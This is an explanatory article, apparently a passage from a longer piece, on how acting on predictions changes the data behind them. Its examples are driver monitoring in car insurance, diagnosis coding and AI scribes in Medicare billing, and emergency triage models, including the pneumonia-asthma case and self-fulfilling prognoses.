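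Monitoring can also change how people drive after it ends. For most drivers in the rental experiment, part of the improvement lasted after the firm switched the devices off, which Lee and colleagues attribute to habit. Others drove worse than before. Lee and colleagues call this *crowding out*, which means that an outside reward displaces a person's own reasons for doing something, so they do less of it once the reward stops. If the riskier driver in the example kept half of the improvement, they would file 0.1125 claims a year, and the insurer would be wrong to use either the monitored rate of 0.075 or the original 0.15.

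Lee and colleagues suggest that insurers first run a pilot study to estimate how the effect of monitoring varies with people's normal driving. Once corrected for this effect, the driving data can classify customers better than profiles do. But an insurer would need to repeat the pilot if it changed its discounts or began attracting different kinds of customers, since either could change how strongly people respond to monitoring.

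### What feedback and money add

The trial by Ebert and colleagues separates the effect of feedback and rewards from the effect of being watched. They recruited drivers across the United States through Facebook and Instagram, used an app to record their driving for six weeks, then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for another 12 weeks. The app kept recording everyone, including the control group, which got no feedback or reward for driving well.

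Drivers in the other three groups could earn up to $100 depending on how safely they drove. One group received weekly text messages about all four behaviours, as in an ordinary insurance programme. For another group, the researchers chose one behaviour at a time and set a weekly target for it. Drivers in the last group chose their own behaviour and target. All three groups improved by similar amounts, although Ebert and colleagues had expected the two more focused approaches to work better because ordinary apps may overwhelm people with too many scores at once.

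| During the 12 weeks | Control group | Three feedback groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 11% to 13% |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.7 to 8.2 | 16% to 21% |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 8.6 to 9.7 | 16% to 25% |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.6 to 3.8 | None |

The results for braking agree with earlier work on real customers. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, found that hard braking fell by an average of 21% after six months of usage-based insurance, while mileage didn't change significantly. Drivers can brake more gently without giving anything up, but most can't easily cut their mileage by moving closer to work.

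Phone use is the most worrying exception, because handling a phone takes a driver's eyes off the road. The researchers blame generous scoring. At the start of the trial, participants handled their phones for about 6% of their driving time, yet their phone scores averaged 92.5 out of 100, while their other scores averaged between 67 and 76. Jeffrey Ebert told Penn Medicine that drivers had in effect received an "A" when they deserved a "C", and had probably worked on the behaviours that seemed to need it. The scoring also affected the group with assigned targets, because the researchers chose each driver's lowest score as the first target, and that would seldom have been phone use.

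This explanation is plausible but untested, as nobody in the trial received a stricter phone score. In earlier experiments, many of the same researchers reduced phone use by targeting it alone, sometimes with weekly cash rewards, so the size and timing of the reward may matter too. Drivers can also learn what to work on from a score that insurers designed to predict accidents. If an insurer scores a behaviour leniently because it adds little to the predictions, that could remove drivers' reason to stop doing it.

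A score can also encourage drivers to take risks. For *Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View*, Quintero and Benenson (2020) interviewed customers and studied 186 enquiries on a German insurer's web forum. They concluded that usage-based insurance provokes dangerous driving in some circumstances. For example, a driver might run an amber light because stopping would count as a hard brake. Ebert and colleagues seem to have had this risk in mind, since one of their text messages told drivers to slam on the brakes if they needed to prevent a crash.

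After the 12 weeks, the feedback and the chance to earn money for safe driving ended, but the app kept recording for another six. Overall safety scores in the three groups stayed about as far above the control group's, although some of the differences in individual behaviours were no longer statistically significant. Ebert and colleagues take this as some reassurance that insurers aren't rewarding people who drive safely only under observation. But everyone was still under observation, and was earning $5 a week for keeping the app running, so the trial doesn't show whether the better driving would last once the recording stopped.

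Other evidence on whether drivers' improvements last after monitoring ends is mixed. The rental drivers kept part of their improvement, but claims rose among Jin and Vasserman's drivers as soon as monitoring ended. SWOV describes a Dutch study by Bolderdijk in which young drivers sped less while speeding affected their premiums, then returned to their old behaviour when the reward stopped.

Ebert estimates that if everyone in the United States joined a programme like the one in the trial, there would be 300,000 fewer crashes a year, out of more than 6 million. The trial measured braking and speeding but not crashes, and its participants had responded to an advertisement for a driving study. Jin and Vasserman's results make a reduction in crashes more believable because they are based on accident claims, although the study did not assign drivers at random. Neither study shows how people would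 respond if monitoring were compulsory.

### Monitoring for a few months or all the time

The same change in behaviour prevents accidents and makes the insurer's records less accurate. In the two-driver example, monitoring prevents 0.08 claims a year, which saves the insurer $320. After monitoring ends, mispricing moves $100 a year from the safer driver to the riskier one, even if the insurer corrects for the average effect. This is unfair to the safer driver, but the money still covers the same accidents. Preventing accidents benefits everyone, including road users who have never dealt with the insurer.

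Jin and Vasserman also estimate that safer driving produced nearly two-thirds of the programme's total gain, which they put at about $13 a year for each driver in the market after subtracting competitors' losses. More accurate prices contributed much less, partly because everyone has to buy liability insurance and few people changed how much they bought.

A short monitoring period loses much of the safety benefit, because most of the improvement may fade when it ends. It also causes the pricing problem, since the insurer measures how people drive when monitored but then covers them when they aren't. Continuous monitoring removes that difference. If the two drivers stayed under observation, they would keep filing 0.045 and 0.075 claims a year, and prices based on those rates would be correct, so the insurer wouldn't need to know how they would drive unobserved.

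Cambridge Mobile Telematics (CMT), which supplied the technology for Ebert and colleagues' app, gives another reason to monitor drivers continuously. Otherwise, a driver who earns a discount in a quiet year keeps it even if their driving later gets worse, as many Americans' did after the pandemic began. CMT reports that long-term users' risk stayed roughly level over that period, while risk varied most among people who moved in and out of monitoring programmes. The company has an interest in selling more monitoring, and its comparison doesn't show that monitoring kept people steady, because steady drivers may be more willing to stay in a programme.

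The case against continuous monitoring is that people dislike it. On Jin and Vasserman's averages, a liability claim costs about $3,300, so preventing 0.009 claims per participant saved around $30 each. That is well below the $93 that the average customer would want to accept a few months of monitoring. The comparison understates the benefit because it leaves out damage to the driver's own car and any harm above the policy's limits. Still, it suggests that a programme may be worthwhile for volunteers, who mind monitoring less than others do, but not for everyone. Permanent monitoring would presumably bother people more. It might also have less effect as they got used to it, but the trials have been too short to test this.

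Records from continuous monitoring would also be misleading about drivers who refuse it. An insurer that trains its model on permanently monitored customers will learn how often people crash while they are being careful. If it uses the same model to price insurance for drivers who refuse monitoring, it will expect too few claims from them, and the error will be largest for those whose driving would have changed the most under monitoring.

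## Health insurance: diagnoses that change when payment depends on them

Car insurers measure driving with sensors, but health insurers rely on diagnoses that doctors and hospitals record. When payment depends on those diagnoses, doctors and hospitals have a reason to record more of them, even if patients are no sicker than before.

The largest example is Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Members can stay in Original Medicare, where the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the plan a fixed amount for each member, and the plan keeps the difference if the member's care costs less. The plan must accept everyone in its area who applies.

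### From diagnosis to payment

Until 2000, the government based its payments to health plans on characteristics such as age, sex and disability, which explained only 1% of the variation in people's medical costs. Plans could therefore profit by attracting healthy members. In 2004 the government introduced a much fuller version of *risk adjustment*, which raises or lowers the payment according to each member's recorded illnesses. The new formula, described in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014), sorted about 15,000 diagnosis codes into seventy disease categories and explained 11% of the variation in costs.

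The formula is a regression that predicts a person's costs from the previous year's diagnoses. Each disease category has a weight, and a member's risk score is the sum of the weights for their diseases, age and other characteristics. A score of 1 stands for the average cost of a person in Original Medicare. Leaving out bonuses and the plans' own bids, the payment is

payment = local base rate × (risk score / normalisation factor) × (1 − coding adjustment)

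The normalisation factor offsets the rise in Original Medicare's average score since the government last set that average to 1. The coding adjustment reduces private plans' scores because the plans record more diagnoses than doctors in Original Medicare do. For 2027, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, set the factor at 1.079 and the adjustment at 5.9% (*Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates*, 2026). If the base rate is $1,000 a month, a diagnosis with a weight of 0.2 brings the plan another $174 a month after both corrections.

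A plan can therefore earn more by recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones. Under earlier versions of the formula, a plan earned more if it recorded "diabetes with complications" where a doctor in Original Medicare might just write "diabetes". The current version gives both the same weight. A plan can also search members' old medical files for diagnoses that nobody reported. From 2027, CMS will generally ignore diagnoses from these searches unless the plan can link them to a particular visit or service. The Justice Department alleged fraudulent coding at Kaiser Permanente, which agreed to pay $556 million to settle the case.

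### Separating coding from illness

A private plan's average risk score could be high because its members are sicker or because it records more of their illnesses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, separated the two by comparing average scores for everyone on Medicare, whichever kind of cover they had, across counties where private enrolment grew at different rates. When someone moves to a private plan, the county's average health stays the same, so its average risk score should too if both kinds of cover record illness alike. If private plans' coding raises scores by 10%, the county average will rise by about 1% when one in ten people on Medicare there moves to a private plan.

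Counties' average risk scores rose with private enrolment. Geruso and Layton estimate that a private plan's members have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in Original Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. Such integration makes it easier for an insurer to get doctors to code diagnoses the way it wants.

The method would fail if private enrolment grew fastest where people were becoming sicker. Geruso and Layton checked death rates and new cancer cases, which coding can't easily change, and found no such pattern. But their data predate the current formula, and some recent research suggests that the difference has narrowed. CMS's 5.9% cut is enough to offset a 6% difference, but offsetting a 16% difference would take a cut of about 14%.

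### Members who cost less than their score predicts

Risk adjustment also changed which people plans wanted to enrol. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of people: healthy people who cost 5, people with cancer in remission who cost 6, and people having chemotherapy who cost 13. Without risk adjustment, the government pays the average of 8 for each person. A plan does best by attracting healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each one.

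With risk adjustment, the government pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone with a cancer diagnosis, which is the average cost for that group. The plan now does best by attracting people in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. If the costs of the two cancer groups were closer together, at 7 and 12, the overpayment would fall to 2.5. The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score, and they vary most among the sick. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, said of the old system that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

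A plan can't refuse an applicant, but its advertising, extra benefits and choice of doctors can appeal to some people more than others. To see whom plans attracted, Brown and colleagues studied people who moved from Original Medicare to a private plan. They used diagnoses and costs from the year before the move, so the plans' own coding can't explain the results.

After 2003, the people who moved had higher risk scores, relative to those who stayed, than earlier movers had. But they cost over $1,200 a year less than people with the same score who stayed. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that risk adjustment reduced overpayments on balance. Their study covers only the first three years of the new formula. For 2007 and 2008, one study found that this kind of selection had decreased, while Medicare's advisory commission found about as much as before.

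### Refitting the formula

Suppose two patients have the same mild kidney disease and will each cost $12,500 next year. Only one patient's doctor records the disease. They belong to a population of 100 people, of whom 80 have healthy kidneys and cost $8,000 each, 10 have mild kidney disease and cost $12,500 each, and 10 have serious kidney disease and cost $18,500 each.

When the government first fits its formula, doctors record only the serious cases of kidney disease. The mild cases are counted among the other 90 people, which brings that group's average cost to $8,500, so the formula adds $10,000 for a recorded diagnosis. Later, doctors record the mild cases too, and the government refits the formula on the new records.

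| Patient | Actual cost | Payment under first formula | Payment after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | $8,000 | $8,500 | $8,000 |
| Mild disease, not recorded | $12,500 | $8,500 | $8,000 |
| Mild disease, recorded | $12,500 | $18,500 | $15,500 |
| Serious disease, recorded | $18,500 | $18,500 | $15,500 |

Under the first formula, a plan that records every mild case receives $1,050,000 for 100 people who cost $950,000, an overpayment of 10.5%, even though every diagnosis is true. Refitting the formula lowers the weight of kidney disease from $10,000 to $7,500 and makes the total payment match the total cost again. But the plan now gains $3,000 on each mild case and loses $3,000 on each serious one, so it has a reason to attract people with mild disease and deter people with serious disease. A plan whose doctors still don't record mild cases loses more on those patients than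 before.

In practice, CMS refits the formula on the records of Original Medicare, not those of private plans. If only the private plans code more, the weights don't adjust for it and the overpayment continues. Unlike a lender's mistakes in approving bad borrowers, this mistake doesn't show up in the data for the next model. CMS adjusts for coding separately, by applying the same percentage cut to every plan. In the example, a 5.9% cut would leave the plan that records every mild case paid 4% more than its costs, and a plan that records only the serious cases paid 5.9% less than its costs.

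Changes in coding can still affect the formula through Original Medicare, where doctors have also been recording more diagnoses. The average risk score there rose by about 8% between 2021 and 2025. For 2027, CMS proposed to refit the formula on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs. The weights for lung and kidney diseases would each have fallen by 14.3% on average. The weight for skin conditions would have risen by 42.9%, mostly because of spending on expensive skin substitutes. CMS examined the changes in the weights and called increased coding in Original Medicare the "primary driver".

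To give plans more time to adjust, CMS then decided to keep the existing formula, fitted on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs. Patil and Schmidt note that the refit and its new normalisation factor would together have cut payments by 3.32%. CMS acknowledges that a formula becomes less accurate as it ages. The normalisation factor keeps the average score in Original Medicare at 1, but it can't correct the weight of one disease relative to another.

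The feedback loop is more direct in Medicare's separate formula for prescription drugs. For 2027, the formula has a set of weights just for people in private plans that cover both medical care and drugs, so how those plans code diagnoses can affect the weights.

### AI tools that write the notes

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's notes. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. Doctors have good reason to want them, because American clinicians spend about seven hours a week on administrative work, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026). Vendors increasingly sell scribes as a source of revenue too. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 article on scribes and coding, quotes one company's claim that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

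Fuller notes can raise a bill by justifying the charge for a more complex visit or by adding diagnoses that move a hospital stay into a higher-paying category. Only the diagnoses count towards a Medicare Advantage risk score, so an extra one may bring the insurer more money from the government, while an employer's health plan just gets a larger bill.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on doctors' billing because it has a comparison group. It covers 1,565 doctors at one health system between January 2023 and April 2025, of whom 698 adopted an AI scribe. UCSF, the researchers' university, reports that adoption was associated with a 5.8% increase in relative value units, which measure the work a doctor bills for. Advisory Board (2026) puts this increase at roughly $3,000 a year per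 doctor.

Some of the increase may come from doctors seeing more patients instead of billing more for each one. Doctors also weren't assigned scribes at random, so those who adopted them may have been about to take on more work anyway. The effect could be larger elsewhere. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, about four times as much.

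Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits they billed at higher levels of complexity rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by up to 20 points for new ones. These figures are weak evidence of AI's effect because the study has no comparison group, most adoption came late in the period, and the rules for coding visits changed in 2021. Across all American physician offices, the share of visits billed under just one of the higher codes also rose, by 6.5 points between 2018 and 2023.

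The main estimate for hospital stays comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, which found that AI-assisted coding helped to add $942 million to its members' costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of the money came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can pick up from a single laboratory result. The association found no matching change in the patients' care and wrote of "a clear disconnect between coding and treatment". But the $942 million is the cost of the whole increase in complex coding since 2023, and the association hasn't shown how much of that increase AI caused.

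### How insurers have responded

Insurers can pay the larger bills, reclassify expensive visits at a lower-paid level, or cut the rates they pay. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in refused claims among doctors who used AI scribes, but their data end in April 2025. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that by July 2026 insurers were taking some of the money back. It also cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that the cost of treating a patient under an employer's plan will rise 9% in 2027, with AI coding tools as the fastest-growing cause.

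The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) objects that some insurers use automated rules to reduce payments without reading the medical notes. Hospitals then have to appeal, and insurers often reverse the decision. If an insurer's software lowers the level of a visit, the level in the insurer's payment records depends on two companies' software as well as on the patient.

### Missed illness or inflated coding

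The American Hospital Association says that AI makes coding more accurate and that hospitals remain legally responsible for the codes they submit. It also says that hospital patients have become sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases now go to outpatient clinics. As evidence, it cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how complex a hospital's cases are. But hospitals calculate this index from billing categories that depend partly on recorded diagnoses, so it would also rise if hospitals coded more diagnoses for equally sick patients.

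Trilliant Health makes a stronger case for the hospitals. Doctors may have under-coded for years because their notes were incomplete or they feared accusations of fraud, and an AI scribe that captures the whole conversation would correct this. The companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead of AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

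The insurers found that treatment didn't change. This is evidence that patients hadn't become sicker, since sicker patients should need more care. It is much weaker evidence that the new diagnoses are false, because a hospital that had always treated mild anaemia but only now started recording it would report more anaemia without changing treatment.

Patients' later costs would be more informative. In the kidney example, patients with newly recorded disease cost $12,500 each, compared with $8,000 for people with healthy kidneys, so the diagnoses reflect real illness. If doctors had instead recorded the disease in 10 people with healthy kidneys, those people would have cost $8,000 each, and refitting would have cut the weight of kidney disease to about $4,700 rather than $7,500. The weight falls in both cases, so the drop in CMS's proposed weights doesn't show that doctors in Original Medicare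 were exaggerating.

Trilliant Health points out that scribes also create a record of each visit that an insurer could audit. A health system could use such recordings to test the tools directly, by recording visits for all its doctors but giving the scribe's notes and suggested codes to a random half. Independent coders would code every visit from the recording, without knowing which doctors had the tool. If the doctors without it billed less than the coders thought justified and those with it matched the coders, the tool would be correcting under-coding. If the doctors with it billed more than the coders thought justified, it would be inflating the bills. If the tools proved accurate, insurers would have no grounds to reject the extra diagnoses, but they could reasonably pay less for each one, since they set the old prices when doctors recorded mainly the more serious cases.

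## Emergency triage: outcomes altered by acting on the score

When emergency department staff act on a triage score, they can change what happens to the patient, including whether the patient survives. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' outcomes is therefore training it partly on the effects of its own care.

*Triage* is the quick assessment, usually by a nurse, that decides how soon a patient sees a doctor and in which part of the department. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) explains that very abnormal vital signs suggest level 1 or 2. The nurse chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on how much of the department's resources they expect the patient to need.

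*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a patient's triage level usually affects their care. Doctors see patients at the top levels immediately. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff treat them quickly without an emergency bed, while those at level 3 tend to wait longer.

### Four possible labels

A triage model needs a label that stands for urgency. Hospital records contain four main candidates, all influenced by triage: the level the nurse assigned, whether doctors admitted the patient, whether the patient went to intensive care, and whether the patient died.

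*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) compares ways of tuning small language models to predict the triage level a nurse assigns. That level is the triage decision itself and doesn't show whether the nurse was right, so a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce nurses' mistakes along with their good judgments. ACEP Now describes the index as relying heavily on intuition, with a risk of bias. Copying nurses might still make triage faster or more consistent.

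Doctors decide whether to admit patients after triage, when more information is available. Nover and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions of admission with those of triage nurses. According to a summary by epocrates, the model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. Such predictions can help a hospital find beds early, but admission is a poor measure of how urgently someone needs a doctor. When the wards are full, doctors may send home people they would otherwise have kept. Triage can also affect who is admitted, because a patient treated promptly for an asthma attack may go home but might need a bed after waiting three hours.

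Admission to intensive care also depends on free beds and on how early treatment began. Death is the least ambiguous outcome, but it is also the one that good care is most meant to prevent. A hospital that counts only deaths on its own premises will miss the worst triage mistakes, in which staff send patients home and they die there.

*From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language-processing tools for emergency departments, notes that models predicting where patients will go next are optimized for overall AUC, although some errors do much more harm than others. For example, a patient sent home with a heart attack may die, whereas an unnecessary admission to a ward takes up a bed.

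### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case of a misleading medical label comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia caught outside hospital. This illness affects more than 3 million Americans a year and leads to over a million hospital admissions, according to seminar slides from Brunel University (2018). *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), by Gregory Cooper and colleagues, compared methods for predicting which patients would die. The idea was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

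Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later described it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But nobody could read a neural network to see what it had learned. Another method was less accurate but produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

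The records correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the project wanted to use its predictions to decide whom to treat at home. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have denied these patients the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

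The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with it, for example by removing asthma from the data or leaving out patients who had it. They rejected the networks because they had no way to find other patterns of this kind. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gives each feature a single weight that a person can see and change.

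A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care. A model that ranked them as low risk would have scored better than one that ranked them as high risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) had died. The model learns a separate risk curve for each feature, and for a few pairs of features, then adds up the results. Doctors can inspect each curve and redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of methods that are much harder to interpret, such as random forests (0.846).

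The new model also associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for a common blood test of kidney function, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well.

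Researchers caught the asthma rule before any hospital acted on it, so the case shows a danger rather than actual harm. It also shows the limits of a readable model. Any doctor would recognise the asthma curve as wrong, but the effect of a history of chest pain is harder to judge without investigating how hospitals had treated those patients.

### What the asthma rule could have done

A hypothetical example shows how much damage such a rule could do. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to all 1,000 of its pneumonia patients with asthma, and 4% of them die, whereas 20% would have died with ordinary care. Its 9,000 other pneumonia patients get ordinary care, and 10% of them die.

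| Patients | Death rate in the records | Death rate with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 4% | 20% |
| Others | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records will rate the asthma patients as less than half as risky as the others. If the hospital acts on that rating and moves the asthma patients to ordinary care, 200 of them will die instead of 40.

Deleting asthma from the data would not prevent this. Of the 10,000 patients in the records, 940 died, so a model with no other information will predict a 9.4% risk for everyone. If the hospital reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 15%, the asthma patients will still get ordinary care, and 200 will still die. To protect them, the model would have to predict a risk close to 20%. That figure can't be estimated from the hospital's records, because none of these patients had ordinary care. A doctor would have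 to supply it from medical knowledge, as Caruana and colleagues suggest when they propose redrawing the curve.

A different label could have helped. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied predicts "critical care", meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care. With this label, all 1,000 asthma patients would count as critical, and the model would rank them at the top because doctors already treated them as urgent. But if doctors habitually overlooked some other group, and those patients survived with lasting damage, the model would learn to rank them too low.

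### Untreated risk and risk under current care

The 20% in the example is the asthma patients' untreated risk, their chance of a bad outcome if they get ordinary care but no special action. The 4% is their *risk under current care*, which includes the effect of whatever staff already do for patients like them.

Write p₀ for the untreated risk, p₁ for the risk with special treatment, and s for the share of similar patients who already get that treatment. If staff choose those patients at random, then

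risk under current care = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀

For the asthma patients, s is 1, so the result is 4%. If the hospital had enough intensive care beds for only half of them, the result would be 12%, and the model would rank them as slightly riskier than the other patients. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore train models that rank the two groups in opposite orders. In practice, staff give scarce beds to the people who look sickest, so the formula is only a rough guide.

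The asthma patients do have a lower risk than others, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively", according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from AAAS on the same case. A triage nurse wants to know their risk without such treatment. Unlike a lender, the hospital has an outcome for every patient, but only under the care that patient received. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care to get better data, so the hospital also can't experiment as easily as a lender can.

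Untreated risk isn't always the right basis for a decision either. Suppose intensive care would cut one patient's risk of death from 30% to 29% and another's from 10% to 4%. The second patient would benefit more from the bed, despite being in less danger without it. When beds are scarce, the hospital needs to know p₀ − p₁, the amount by which treatment lowers each patient's risk.

### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

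A prediction defeats itself when people act on it and prevent the outcome. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Their untreated risk of death is 30%, while the other 900 have a risk of 5%. Before the hospital used the alarm, nobody got special treatment, and 75 patients died. Now doctors see the 100 flagged patients immediately, which cuts their risk to 6%, and 51 patients die.

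Of the alarm's 100 warnings, 94 now look false because the patients survived. The alarm saved 24 of them and the other 70 would have survived anyway, but the records don't show which patients belong to which group. The model's measured AUC has fallen from 0.66 to 0.51, barely better than chance.

A prediction fulfils itself when acting on it brings about the predicted outcome, as when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withdraw treatment that would have worked. Doctors sometimes give less treatment to patients with a poor outlook, and can have good reasons for it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) mentions the rationing of ventilators in a pandemic, and small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to spare patients burdensome treatment that is unlikely to help.

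Self-defeating predictions can also do harm. If a hospital had acted on the asthma rule, many of the patients it ranked as safe would have died. A routine accuracy check would have revealed the mistake, but only after those deaths. A harmful prediction that fulfils itself is harder to catch because it passes that check.

### A model that stays accurate and does harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with palliative radiotherapy, which eases the symptoms of advanced cancer but has side effects. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to treat fewer people, so it keeps the therapy for patients with the best chance of living another six months. It trains a model to predict this from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn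 it from the patients it helps most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the centre used to treat all of them.

| Patients alive after six months | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Withdrawing treatment from the patients with fast-growing tumours leads to twenty more deaths within six months, and it also improves the model's AUC. These patients were already doing worse, so losing treatment widens the gap between the two groups and makes survival easier to predict.

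Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a simple setting with two kinds of patient. Before the model is used, either everyone gets the treatment or no one does. Afterwards, only one kind gets it. If the treatment never hurts either kind, and the patients who get it are those with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall, however accurate the model was at the start. If everyone used to get the treatment and it helped the patients who no longer get it, using the model has harmed them without lowering the AUC.

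In this setting, a hospital can work out whether the model helped or hurt, but it needs to know more than how the AUC changed:

| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

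The alarm belongs in the first row, where a falling AUC is a good sign because it means high-risk patients no longer die so much more often than the rest. The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row.

Hospitals also check a model's *calibration*. If it is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival will survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment didn't affect. A model that improves or worsens outcomes will therefore become miscalibrated.

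If nothing else changed, the direction of a model's error suggests whether acting on its predictions harmed or helped patients. The radiotherapy model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do, a sign of harm. The alarm predicts 30 deaths, but only 6 occur, a sign of benefit. A hospital that refits its model to the new records will lose this evidence. The new radiotherapy model will correctly predict 20% survival, and the low figure will seem to justify withholding the treatment.

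These theorems show what can happen, but not how often it does. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming unusually large treatment effects, and some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. But the theorem applies to hospitals that treat everyone or no one, which real hospitals rarely do. Even the pneumonia case falls outside it, because doctors were already treating patients with asthma differently from others.

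Emergency departments mostly give priority to the patients at highest risk, and early treatment mostly helps them. Acting on a good triage model's predictions should therefore tend to prevent the outcomes it predicts, making the model look less accurate in use. Harmful self-fulfilling predictions are more likely where doctors use a score to limit care, as they might for a very frail patient.

### AI advice in three emergency departments

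Most research on AI triage measures how well models predict outcomes in existing records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026), by Ashour, Sami and colleagues, reviews 27 studies of triage technology. It combines four that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults and finds an average AUC of 0.874. Ashour and colleagues estimate that, in every 10,000 visits, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness but add 45 to 120 false alarms. These are projections, however, and they stress that a high AUC does not establish that patients do better.

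In a study published in NEJM AI in February 2025, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues examined an AI triage tool in actual use at three emergency departments in one American health system. The departments began using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each department's start with the 180 days after. Levin and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, describe the tool and repeat the study's main results in their economic analysis.

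When a patient arrives, the tool predicts their chances of critical care, emergency surgery and admission from their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and how they got to the hospital. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the predicted chance of admission. The recommendation and the reasons for it appear on the nurse's screen within seconds, and the nurse is free to choose another level.

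| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses put far more patients in the low-urgency levels after the tool arrived, with visits at levels 4 and 5 rising by about 12,400. Some of this could be due to a change in who came, because total visits rose by about 7,800 and the extra patients may have had milder problems. But even if every extra patient had a minor complaint, nurses would probably have placed some 4,500 of the low-urgency patients at a higher level before the tool.

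The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. They also say the faster flow made room for the extra patients. If so, the tool changed who received care as well as how urgently they received it. Hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million.

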